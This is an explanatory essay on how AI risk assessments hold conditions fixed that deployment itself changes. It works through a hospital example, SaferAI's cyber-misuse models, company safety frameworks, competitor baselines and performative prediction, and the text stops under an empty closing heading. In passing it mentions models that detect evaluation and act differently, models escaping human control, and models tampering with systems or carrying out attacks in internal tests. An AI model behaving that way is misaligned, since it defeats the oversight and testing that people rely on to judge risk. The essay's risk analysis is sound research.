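# AI risk analyses that hold the world fixed while AI changes it

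## What it means for a risk analysis to hold the world fixed

An AI risk analysis estimates how much harm an AI system will do and how likely that harm is, usually before a company releases or adopts the system. The estimate always depends on facts about the world around the system, such as who checks its work, who might use it for an attack, how well the likely victims defend themselves, and what the law allows. Analysts commonly take these facts as they stand on the day of the assessment, but wide use of the system can change them.

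Suppose a hospital group wants a language model to draft the summaries patients take home at discharge, including their medicines and doses. The group discharges 400,000 patients a year, and in testing one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error, which amounts to 2,000 a year. Pharmacists read every draft and catch 95% of these errors in the trial, so 100 a year would reach patients, compared with 300 when doctors write the summaries by hand. The safety committee approves the model, which is the right decision on those figures. Three years later, the group has cut half the pharmacist posts because the drafts are mostly fine, and the newer pharmacists have never had to write a summary themselves. Pharmacists now catch 60% of the dangerous errors. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but 800 of its 2,000 dangerous errors a year now reach patients.

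Every number the committee used was correct at the time. The mistake was to treat the pharmacists as part of the scenery.

### The parts of a risk estimate

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. The paper also separates risk from hazard, which is a source of danger, and says that risk roughly equals hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowing boat but little in the liner Queen Elizabeth. In the hospital, the model's errors are the hazard and the pharmacists are the safeguard.

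For AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into arithmetic. They multiply how often something sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence then happens, and the size of the resulting harm. With the sequence split into steps:

risk = f × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × H

Here f is the number of initiating events a year, each p is the probability that one step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and H is the harm. The p's account for safeguards. If a reviewer catches 95 errors in 100, the probability that an error gets past review is 0.05. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split f into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes. The cyber-attack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) use the same division.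 Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a single product because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, but an analysis uses the same quantities whether or not it multiplies them together.

Deployment can change nearly all of them.

| Part of the estimate | In the hospital | How wide use can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 2,000 drafts a year with a dangerous error | Managers extend the model to outpatient letters, so there are more drafts |
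| Probability that each step succeeds | The patient follows the wrong instruction | Family doctors stop double-checking documents that are usually right |
| Safeguards | Pharmacists catch 95 errors in 100 | Fewer posts and less practice |
| Size of harm | Injury from a wrong dose | The staff who once made follow-up calls have gone, so help comes later |
| The list of scenarios itself | Wrong doses | A new entry: the model goes down and few people can write summaries quickly |

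What a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner does to a body is one of the few things here that stays put.

### Exogenous, endogenous and feedback

A quantity is exogenous when the analyst sets it from outside the risk model, and endogenous when the model determines it. In *Endogenous Risk*, the economists Danielsson and Shin (2002) explain the difference with two gambling games. Bets don't affect where a roulette wheel stops, but the outcome of a poker game depends on what the other players do. They criticized banks' risk managers for treating markets like roulette, and the hospital committee made the same mistake about staffing.

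Analysts have to treat some quantities as exogenous because, as Ford (2019) notes, no completely closed system exists in reality. Richardson (2010) quotes a rule from Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, that a model's boundary should enclose the smallest number of components that can generate the behaviour under study. If that behaviour is harm to patients over several years, the pharmacy budget belongs inside the boundary.

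Once a quantity is endogenous, it can influence its own causes, creating a feedback loop. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the initial change. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the cycle repeats until the hum becomes a howl. Balancing feedback counteracts the initial change, as when a thermostat turns the heating on as a room cools and off once it is warm.

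The hospital could have both kinds of feedback loop. In the reinforcing loop, overstretched pharmacists find fewer errors, managers take the shorter error log as proof that the model is reliable, and they cut more pharmacist posts. In the balancing loop, a patient dies, an inquiry follows, and the group hires pharmacists back. Whether errors settle at 800 a year or keep rising depends on which loop is stronger and how quickly each one works.

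### The definition, and three things it is not

A fixed-world analysis is a risk analysis in which deploying an AI does not change the conditions that turn its capabilities into harm. The risk, R(d, w), depends on the deployment d (which system, how many users, for how long) and on those conditions, w. In a fixed-world analysis, the analyst calculates R(d, w₀), where w₀ is the conditions as they would be without the deployment. An analyst who lets the conditions respond to the deployment calculates R(d, w(d)). For the hospital, the two results are 100 and 800.

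The assumption also affects estimates of marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline state of the world. With handwritten summaries as the baseline, the committee's figure was 200 fewer errors a year, but including the response changes it to 500 more.

A fixed-world analysis can let w₀ change over time, say because many pharmacists will soon retire, as long as the change is the same with and without the AI. An analysis can also fix some conditions and let others respond to the AI. Murray and colleagues ask their experts whether a capable model would lead less skilled attackers to try, so the number of attackers does respond in their method. Defences are harder to treat this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes most current risk models as snapshots of a likely attack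 against an assumed defence.

Holding the world fixed is a separate problem from ordinary uncertainty about the future. The committee could have put the catch rate somewhere between 92 and 97 in 100 and run thousands of simulations across that range. The range would reflect uncertainty about the catch rate of today's pharmacists. A bigger trial would narrow it, probably around 95, and the eventual rate of 60 would still be far outside it.

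This also differs from distribution shift with outside causes. Distribution shift is the machine-learning term for a system being used on cases that differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. A new strain of flu might fill the wards with patients unlike last year's, and the model might handle them badly. The test is whether the condition would have changed if nobody had deployed the system. The flu would have come anyway, but the pharmacists' jobs probably wouldn't have changed.

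Finally, a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in the test than in use. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues raised this "evaluation awareness" as a reason to distrust benchmark scores. The hospital case is different because the model behaves the same way in testing and in use, but the estimate still fails.

### Where the criticism comes from

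The idea is much older than current AI. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. They estimated from past data how households and firms behave, entered a new policy, and read off the result. In Lucas's notation the economy moves according to

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy variables, e is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra pound people spend. The comparison means something only if θ stays the same when x changes. But θ summarises decisions that people made in light of the policies they expected. If the government changes the policy, people expect something else and decide differently, and θ moves. Lucas's conclusion was that θ has to be a function of the policy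 rule.

The error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment as if firms believed the credit was permanent. But governments wanted the credit as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects a credit to lapse has a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that stays off for five years on average and then lasts about one. He calculated that it would affect the amount of equipment firms wanted about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implied, though he thought more realistic delays would reduce that somewhat.

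Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that this success is no evidence of how they perform when someone uses them to choose a policy. This seems to be the most useful part of his argument for AI risk analysis. A successful pilot likewise shows only that the risk estimate holds under the pilot's conditions and staffing.

The parallel is imperfect because Lucas's firms change course in response to something they foresee, whereas a pharmacist can lose skill without foreseeing anything. Lucas's remedy, modelling people's expectations, would help predict the managers' budgets but do little to predict the pharmacists' skill. The logical point still holds, because it requires only that some number in the estimate depends on the thing being evaluated.

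A second root is in political science. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that people sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system does something unintended, and misuse, where a person does harm with it. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for adding a "structural" perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment people act in and the incentives they face, and how those in turn shape decisions about the technology. Their historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few wanted. Historians still dispute this reading, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended and without being misused.

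Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other example shows structure affecting technology. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They compare such accidents to avalanches, and suggest that it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

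The hospital's extra 700 errors are structural in this sense. But an analyst could accept everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote and still produce a fixed-world analysis by entering "competitive pressure" as one more constant, because structural risk is a kind of cause, not a way of calculating.

More recent critics object to the calculation itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists two-way feedback between social and technical systems among the things traditional assessment fails to capture. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) extends the criticism to regulation, arguing that laws that sort AI systems into risk classes assume stable boundaries and causal pathways, while firms redesign their products around the classes. Paz concludes that no refinement of risk assessment can fix this, which looks too strong. Lucas addressed the same difficulty by including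 in the model how behavior depends on policy, and *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to do this with existing models, by letting expectations respond to the policy. Paz also recommends simulations in which the actors adapt, and these are hard to distinguish from a better risk model.

### Why analysts hold things constant

Analysts have decent reasons for holding the world fixed, and one is tractability. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated; a model with ten parameters has forty-five. Modelling these links well takes a lot of work, so most current models assume the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Adding defenders who respond, or quantities that change from month to month, is technically feasible, but it gives experts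 more numbers to guess, and the extra guesswork can outweigh the gain in realism. Some common tools can't represent loops at all. A standard Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, doesn't allow a chain of arrows to lead back to where it started.

Holding the world fixed also makes risk analyses comparable. If one developer assumes that defences will improve and another assumes that they won't, a regulator cannot tell whose model is more dangerous. Analysts also need a fixed background to isolate a single cause, because if staffing, law and the AI system all change together, it is hard to tell how much of the harm the system caused. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method, and do not claim that it suits diffuse risks that build through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

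### When the simplification can reverse the answer

Wrongly treating a quantity as constant does not always lead to a wrong decision. The hospital was choosing between the model, which would produce 2,000 dangerous drafts a year, and doctors who let 300 errors through. The model is the better choice as long as the pharmacists catch more than 85% of those drafts. If their catch rate had slipped from 95% to 90%, twice as many errors would have got through as the committee estimated, but its decision would still have been right. At 60%, the decision is wrong. Nobody on the committee asked whether the catch rate could plausibly fall below 85%, which they could have considered without an accurate forecast of staffing in three years' time.

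Small trials often fail to reveal this sort of reversal. Danielsson and Shin give the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed so violently under its first crowds that it stayed shut for more than 18 months. The engineers had presumably reasoned that if a thousand people walk at random, the chance that they all fall into step is close to zero. But when a bridge moves sideways, everyone on it adjusts their footing at the same moment, which pushes the bridge further and makes everyone adjust again. Given a gust of wind and enough people, walking in step becomes close to certain. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge and then grew sharply with ten more, so the bridge would have passed a trial with 150 walkers.

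Danielsson and Shin accept that treating risk as exogenous does little harm in ordinary trading conditions, but risk management is meant for conditions that aren't ordinary. Something similar is probably true of AI. Holding the world fixed is fairly safe for a small deployment over a short period, when the result is far from the level that would change the decision. It is least safe when a system spreads widely, when a reinforcing loop is operating, or when the estimate barely meets the required threshold.

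In the hospital, only one condition changed in response to AI, but across a society many can, and most of them belong to the economy, institutions or oversight. The economy covers who does which work, what an attack or a defence costs, and how heavily firms depend on the same few systems. For institutions, the main concern here is governance capacity, the ability of public bodies to learn what AI systems do, decide on rules and enforce them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) urges assessors to include effects on human institutions and to keep monitoring them after release. Oversight capacity is people's ability to check and correct the work of AI systems with whatever tools they have, and it includes the pharmacists' ability to do so. Any of the three could get stronger or weaker as AI spreads, so the definition alone does not determine whether a fixed-world estimate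 is too low or too high.

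## What current AI risk assessments hold constant

The hospital committee is fictional, but published assessments of AI risk make the same assumption, and some state it outright. One of the most detailed is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by a team led by the research organisation SaferAI. It estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyber attack, first without useful AI and then with it.

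### A model of attack without a model of defence

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a major state's spies stealing secrets. The others are data theft, the harvesting and resale of passwords, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, ransomware, and sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, once against small targets and once against large ones, so the team could see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. For each scenario, the team multiplied the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

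The team estimated these four factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then linked them to two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks): Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Roughly, the team asked its experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Nine cybersecurity specialists answered for ransomware against small firms, and the team used language models to play the experts for the other eight scenarios. It then ran simulations to combine the answers into a range of yearly damage.

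With the best AI systems of the time, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The team attributed this partly to the simulated experts' view that the tools of the day would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also often narrower than those in the baseline data, which lowered the average by cutting off the most expensive outcomes. These narrow ranges are a good reason to follow the team's advice against using its exact figures for decisions.

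The team calls its links between test scores and damage "static, forward-looking mappings from AI capabilities to real-world risks". They are forward-looking because a user can enter a score that no model has reached and read off the damage, and static because the rest of the world stays as the experts pictured it when they answered. Those answers do reflect a little of the world's response. For example, attempts per attacker never contributed most to the change in damage, and the simulated experts' reasons included a greater risk of detection by the police. But the team didn't model the police, so the guess about their response is contained in another number, where a reader can't inspect it.

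The team deliberately held some conditions fixed. It assumed that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, because people keep finding ways round developers' safeguards. It also left out new defences that organisations might adopt in response, arguing that "attackers are likely to be faster adopters than defenders".

### Does it matter who adopts AI first?

The team cites two earlier works for this claim and gives no figure for how far behind the defenders are. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't justify leaving the defenders out altogether.

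Suppose criminals launch 10,000 attacks of some kind each year and 2% succeed. AI immediately raises the success rate to 4%, and defenders take a full year to bring it back down to 2%. The attackers were faster, as the team assumed, and a static model correctly predicts 400 successful attacks in the first year instead of 200. But because the model holds the rate at 4%, it predicts 1,200 successful attacks over three years, which is 600 more than without AI. The true total is 800, or 200 more, so the model overstates the added harm by a factor of three.

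Knowing who moved first helps less the further ahead a static mapping is meant to apply. The reason is therefore a decent one for a forecast of the next few months, but much weaker for the hypothetical system that solves every benchmark task. Nobody knew when such a system would arrive, and defenders would be adapting in the meantime.

Defenders could also respond badly. If firms buy AI security tools and dismiss their analysts, as the hospital group did with its pharmacists, the success rate could rise above 4%, making the static model too optimistic. Attackers change their methods too. The SaferAI team gives the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. The team accepts that models like its own will need constant updating and replacement. It also hopes that security teams will use the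 results to choose their defences, and any that do will change the conditions on which the estimate is based.

Jackson and colleagues make this complaint more generally in a passage on the "static nature of risk models". They point out that attackers and defenders react to each other during a single attack, which can last for weeks, and that the usual methods of attack and defence also shift from month to month. One typical attack sequence might therefore fail to represent even a year of risk.

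### Why a standard Bayesian network cannot hold a loop

Some of the difficulty comes from the tools. The SaferAI team arranged its factors as a Bayesian network, which can't contain loops because it calculates the probability of a complete state of affairs by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

Suppose attacks are either frequent or rare, defences are either strong or weak, and each depends on the other. Attacks are frequent with probability 0.2 when defences are strong and 0.8 when they are weak. Defences are strong with probability 0.9 when attacks are frequent and 0.3 when they are rare. Multiplying as the network would gives:

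| Attacks | Defences | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Strong | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Frequent | Weak | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Rare | Strong | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Rare | Weak | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |

These four cases cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.64. The calculation has no variable to start from, and its results aren't probabilities. If the analyst lets influence run in only one direction, the total returns to 1. The analyst could instead give each month its own copy of the variables, so that January's attacks affect February's defences, but would then have to estimate many more numbers.

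The SaferAI team writes that its models "can be readily extended" to cover defenders. That is true when the influence runs one way, as when better AI leads to better defences. An earlier proposal for setting risk thresholds, by Jackson and different co-authors, includes defensive measures as causes in a Bayesian network. Extending the models is harder once attackers react to the new defences and defenders react to that. Even without such a loop, extra causes add work for experts, who have to fill in a table of 1,024 rows for a variable with ten yes-or-no causes.

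### The disappearing world without AI

To say how much AI adds, an analyst also needs to know what would happen without it. The SaferAI team defined its baseline as a world where attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task. Most of its statistics cover roughly the previous two or three years, which the team describes as a time before attackers used AI widely. To support this, it notes that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench, or five of 40 tasks. But that result doesn't meet the team's own definition, which requires that AI solve none.

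This will be harder in later studies. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without advanced AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it in ways that outsiders can't see. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. The workshop paper suggests that the only way to measure AI's contribution may eventually be to recruit people, give AI to some of them and compare the results.

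Such experiments are useful, but they don't recreate the conditions that existed before people used AI. A volunteer who works without AI in 2028 may have spent years learning with it, much as the hospital's newer pharmacists have never written a summary themselves. If people have lost skills, the group without AI will do worse than a similar group would have done in 2022, so AI's contribution will look larger, whereas it will look smaller if AI has taught them things. Some trials are also impossible to run realistically, and the SaferAI team gives the example of a state's best hackers attacking espionage targets.

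### Thresholds that assume today's world

AI companies mostly publish safety frameworks instead of estimating yearly damage. These frameworks set out the dangerous abilities the companies will test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework by October 2025. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the extra protections become necessary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold is not released until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

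Where to set a threshold depends on the world around the model. Suppose a company will tolerate ten successful attacks a year and expects 1,000 attempts. It can then accept a model that gives each attempt up to a 1% chance of success, so a model at 0.8% passes. If the model becomes popular and there are 2,000 attempts, the acceptable chance falls to 0.5%, and the same model is now over the limit.

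The wording of a threshold sometimes reveals the assumption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that could help a well-funded team create new chemical or biological weapons. It applies when AI can replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". But if AI makes that expertise plentiful, the main barrier may become something else, such as materials or laboratory equipment. The risk would then depend more on who can get those than on whether the next model has slightly more expertise.

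Another threshold in the same policy lets one condition vary, which is how the AI system is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic calls it a "capability or usage threshold", and a system could cross it just because an organisation gave it more to do. A hospital with such a rule would have had to reassess its model when it cut the pharmacist posts.

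Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". But a company has to write its thresholds before most of those choices are made, so it has to assume something about them.

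Both companies are now moving towards written arguments about safety. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its current policy asks developers for a strong argument that risks are under control, because Anthropic found fixed lists of protections for future models too rigid.

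On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described its threshold framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework built around safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. A safety case could include a section on how the world will respond to a model, but it doesn't have to, and a safety case that assumes defenders will stay as they are today is still a fixed-world analysis.

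### The gap between a test and real use

Companies largely rely on tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and these tests also hold conditions fixed. Jackson and colleagues describe a gap between what evaluations measure and what risk modelers need to know. Evaluators keep conditions simple and controlled so that others can repeat their tests and compare models fairly. Risk modelers need to know what happens when opponents adapt, settings differ and the route to harm has many steps, some of them taken by people. In Jackson and colleagues' view, a benchmark score shows that an ability exists but is poor evidence of how often anyone will use it to do harm.

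Analysts commonly fill the gap with expert judgment, as the SaferAI team did. The workshop paper says this partly makes up for weak tests, and warns that relying on it heavily moves the uncertainty into the experts' opinions without reducing it.

More realistic tests help, and participants in the workshop welcomed open-ended evaluations such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute, which come closer to real conditions than a list of puzzles. But a test that is realistic on the day can still miss changes that come later. The hospital's trial was realistic, with its own pharmacists reading real drafts, yet it missed the later fall in their catch rate. A cyber range with expert human defenders would have the same limitation if firms later replaced those experts with software.

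### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Many of these judgments concern marginal risk, meaning the risk added over some baseline, rather than total (absolute) risk. Williams and colleagues think this is generally sensible, since comparisons are easier to make than estimates of rare catastrophes. They list several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline matters a great deal when earlier deployments have changed the world.

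Three years on, 800 dangerous errors a year reach the hospital's patients. The supplier offers a new version that makes a dangerous error in one draft in 250 instead of one in 200, which would mean 1,600 dangerous drafts a year. Pharmacists catch 60% of these, so 640 would reach patients. The new version would prevent 160 errors a year compared with a post-AI baseline (the hospital as it is now), but add 340 compared with a pre-AI baseline (the 300 errors a year when summaries were handwritten).

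Both figures are correct. A committee choosing between the old version and the new one should use the first figure and buy the new version. The second figure shows that patients are worse off than before the hospital adopted AI, which the committee will never learn if it compares each version only with the last. The decline in the number of pharmacists has become part of the baseline, so comparisons between later versions don't count it. The hospital may not be able to return to its pre-AI baseline of 300 by switching the model off, because its doctors are out of practice at writing summaries and it has half as many pharmacists to check them.

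The same thing can happen across an industry. If companies release ten models in turn and each raises the existing risk by 5%, the final risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original.

| Release | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the level before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10th | 5% | 62.9% |

If regulators blocked any model that added more than 10% to the previous level of risk, all ten would pass, but the second would be blocked if they measured from the starting point. The steps also grow in absolute terms, so the tenth adds 7.8% of the original risk while still counting as 5%. In practice, nobody could measure steps this small. The ranges in the SaferAI study are probably far too wide to reveal a 5% rise, so each company could honestly report that it had found no meaningful increase. Williams and colleagues note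 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

Fixing the baseline at a past date keeps later releases from shifting it. In its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares what a team could do with its model to what the team could do in a world with only the best AI of 2023. But 2023 becomes harder to reconstruct each year, for the reasons Jackson and colleagues give. Comparing against a fixed date also can't show which release increased the risk, or whether the latest one raised or lowered it.

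Anthropic faced a subtler version of the problem with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. AI tools might keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that, because the easy discoveries had run out. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than in the past. In version 3.4 Anthropic decided that it would not treat the threshold as crossed in such a case, since a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same. That seems right for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it means AI could come to do a very large share of the research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as other things were slowing progress down.

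### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The most disputed baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. Some of these provisions let a company relax its own protections, while others only affect whether a model counts as dangerous.

| Company and date of framework | Comparison | What can follow |
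|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A developer that passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk |
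| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models with weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | The same threat without this particular model | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download | Microsoft takes the added ability into account |
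| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Its thresholds concern material help beyond these |

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but it is narrower than its critics might suggest. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also announce any change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

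One argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model may protect nobody if a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model. The safeguards still take money and time. Williams and colleagues suspect that developers adopt the clauses partly because they fear falling behind, although none of the frameworks mentions this. Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops to improve safety while others press on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

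The argument works only if a company can judge its rival correctly. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. An outsider sees much less, since rivals keep some safeguards confidential and others don't show in a model's answers. Mistakes about a rival could easily favour the company making them, because overrating the rival's abilities or underrating its safeguards gives the company a reason to relax its own safeguards.

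Even with perfect information, the total risk might rise. Williams and colleagues name several conditions that would have to hold for the total risk from misuse not to rise. Attackers would need to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The last condition looks especially doubtful, because two models with different strengths may do more together than either can alone.

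The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second company that drops its protections exposes its own users to the same danger, whether or not another chatbot was already unsafe. Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, before counting any ways they might help each other.

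More seriously, each clause lets a company adjust to its rivals' conduct as if that conduct were exogenous, when the rivals may have similar clauses and be adjusting too. One careless release gives several companies a reason to relax their safeguards, and each company that does so gives the others a further reason, creating reinforcing feedback. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its own safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful developer. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version of this, a race to the bottom, and a gradual one in which small relaxations add up unnoticed. They base their argument on how companies have written the clauses and give no case of a company relaxing its safeguards under one.

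Other industries use comparisons differently. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one, so the comparison can only raise standards. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. The law may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. For AI, the EU's code of practice appears to let a company consider how its model compares with open models when deciding how well to secure it against theft, but it is unclear whether the code allows this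 for other safety measures.

### How Anthropic now separates overall from marginal risk

Anthropic's policy no longer contains the clause in the table. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally.

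Version 3.4 still takes competitors into account, but its specific commitments now push towards more caution. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary until it does. Neither commitment applies when competitors are close behind and careless, which is the situation the old clause addressed. In that case, Anthropic has its own baseline plans and says it would strongly consider a pause.

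So that a small marginal risk doesn't hide a large total, the policy also requires Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its protections. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little risk, it must explain how they compare with competitors' models and how this affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

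This solves much of the baseline problem, but an estimate of absolute risk can also hold the world fixed, as the hospital's figure of 100 errors a year did. Each of Anthropic's reports describes the company's models and protections as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must also include plans for monitoring risks afterwards, but the policy does not specifically require Anthropic to forecast how attackers, customers or its own staff will change their behaviour because of the models.

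Frequent reports do catch some changes after they happen. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for one group of risks, which includes AI models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including cyber attacks that three models carried out during internal tests.

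## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are judged on

When a model's accuracy slips, machine-learning engineers retrain it on recent data, which is a form of frequent reassessment. This works well if the world changed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another, and the process may never settle, or may settle on a bad outcome.

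*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) analyzes this problem mathematically. The paper calls a prediction performative when that prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory is about prediction errors rather than catastrophes, but it shows precisely what an evaluator misses by holding the world fixed.

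### The distribution map and performative risk

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model's examples all come from one fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each combination of facts and outcomes turns up. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution that the world produces once model θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, that model θ incurs on an example z, its performative risk is

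PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice because it both makes the predictions and shapes the data. The structure is the same as in R(d, w(d)), the risk of a deployment under the conditions it creates, with prediction error in place of harm.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so that retraining would return it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. An engineer can check for stability by collecting data while the model is in use and testing every rival on those data. Checking for optimality requires knowing how each rival would perform on the data that the rival itself would produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this makes optimality much harder to certify. A stability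 check is a kind of fixed-world analysis, since it compares all the candidates on data produced under the current model.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

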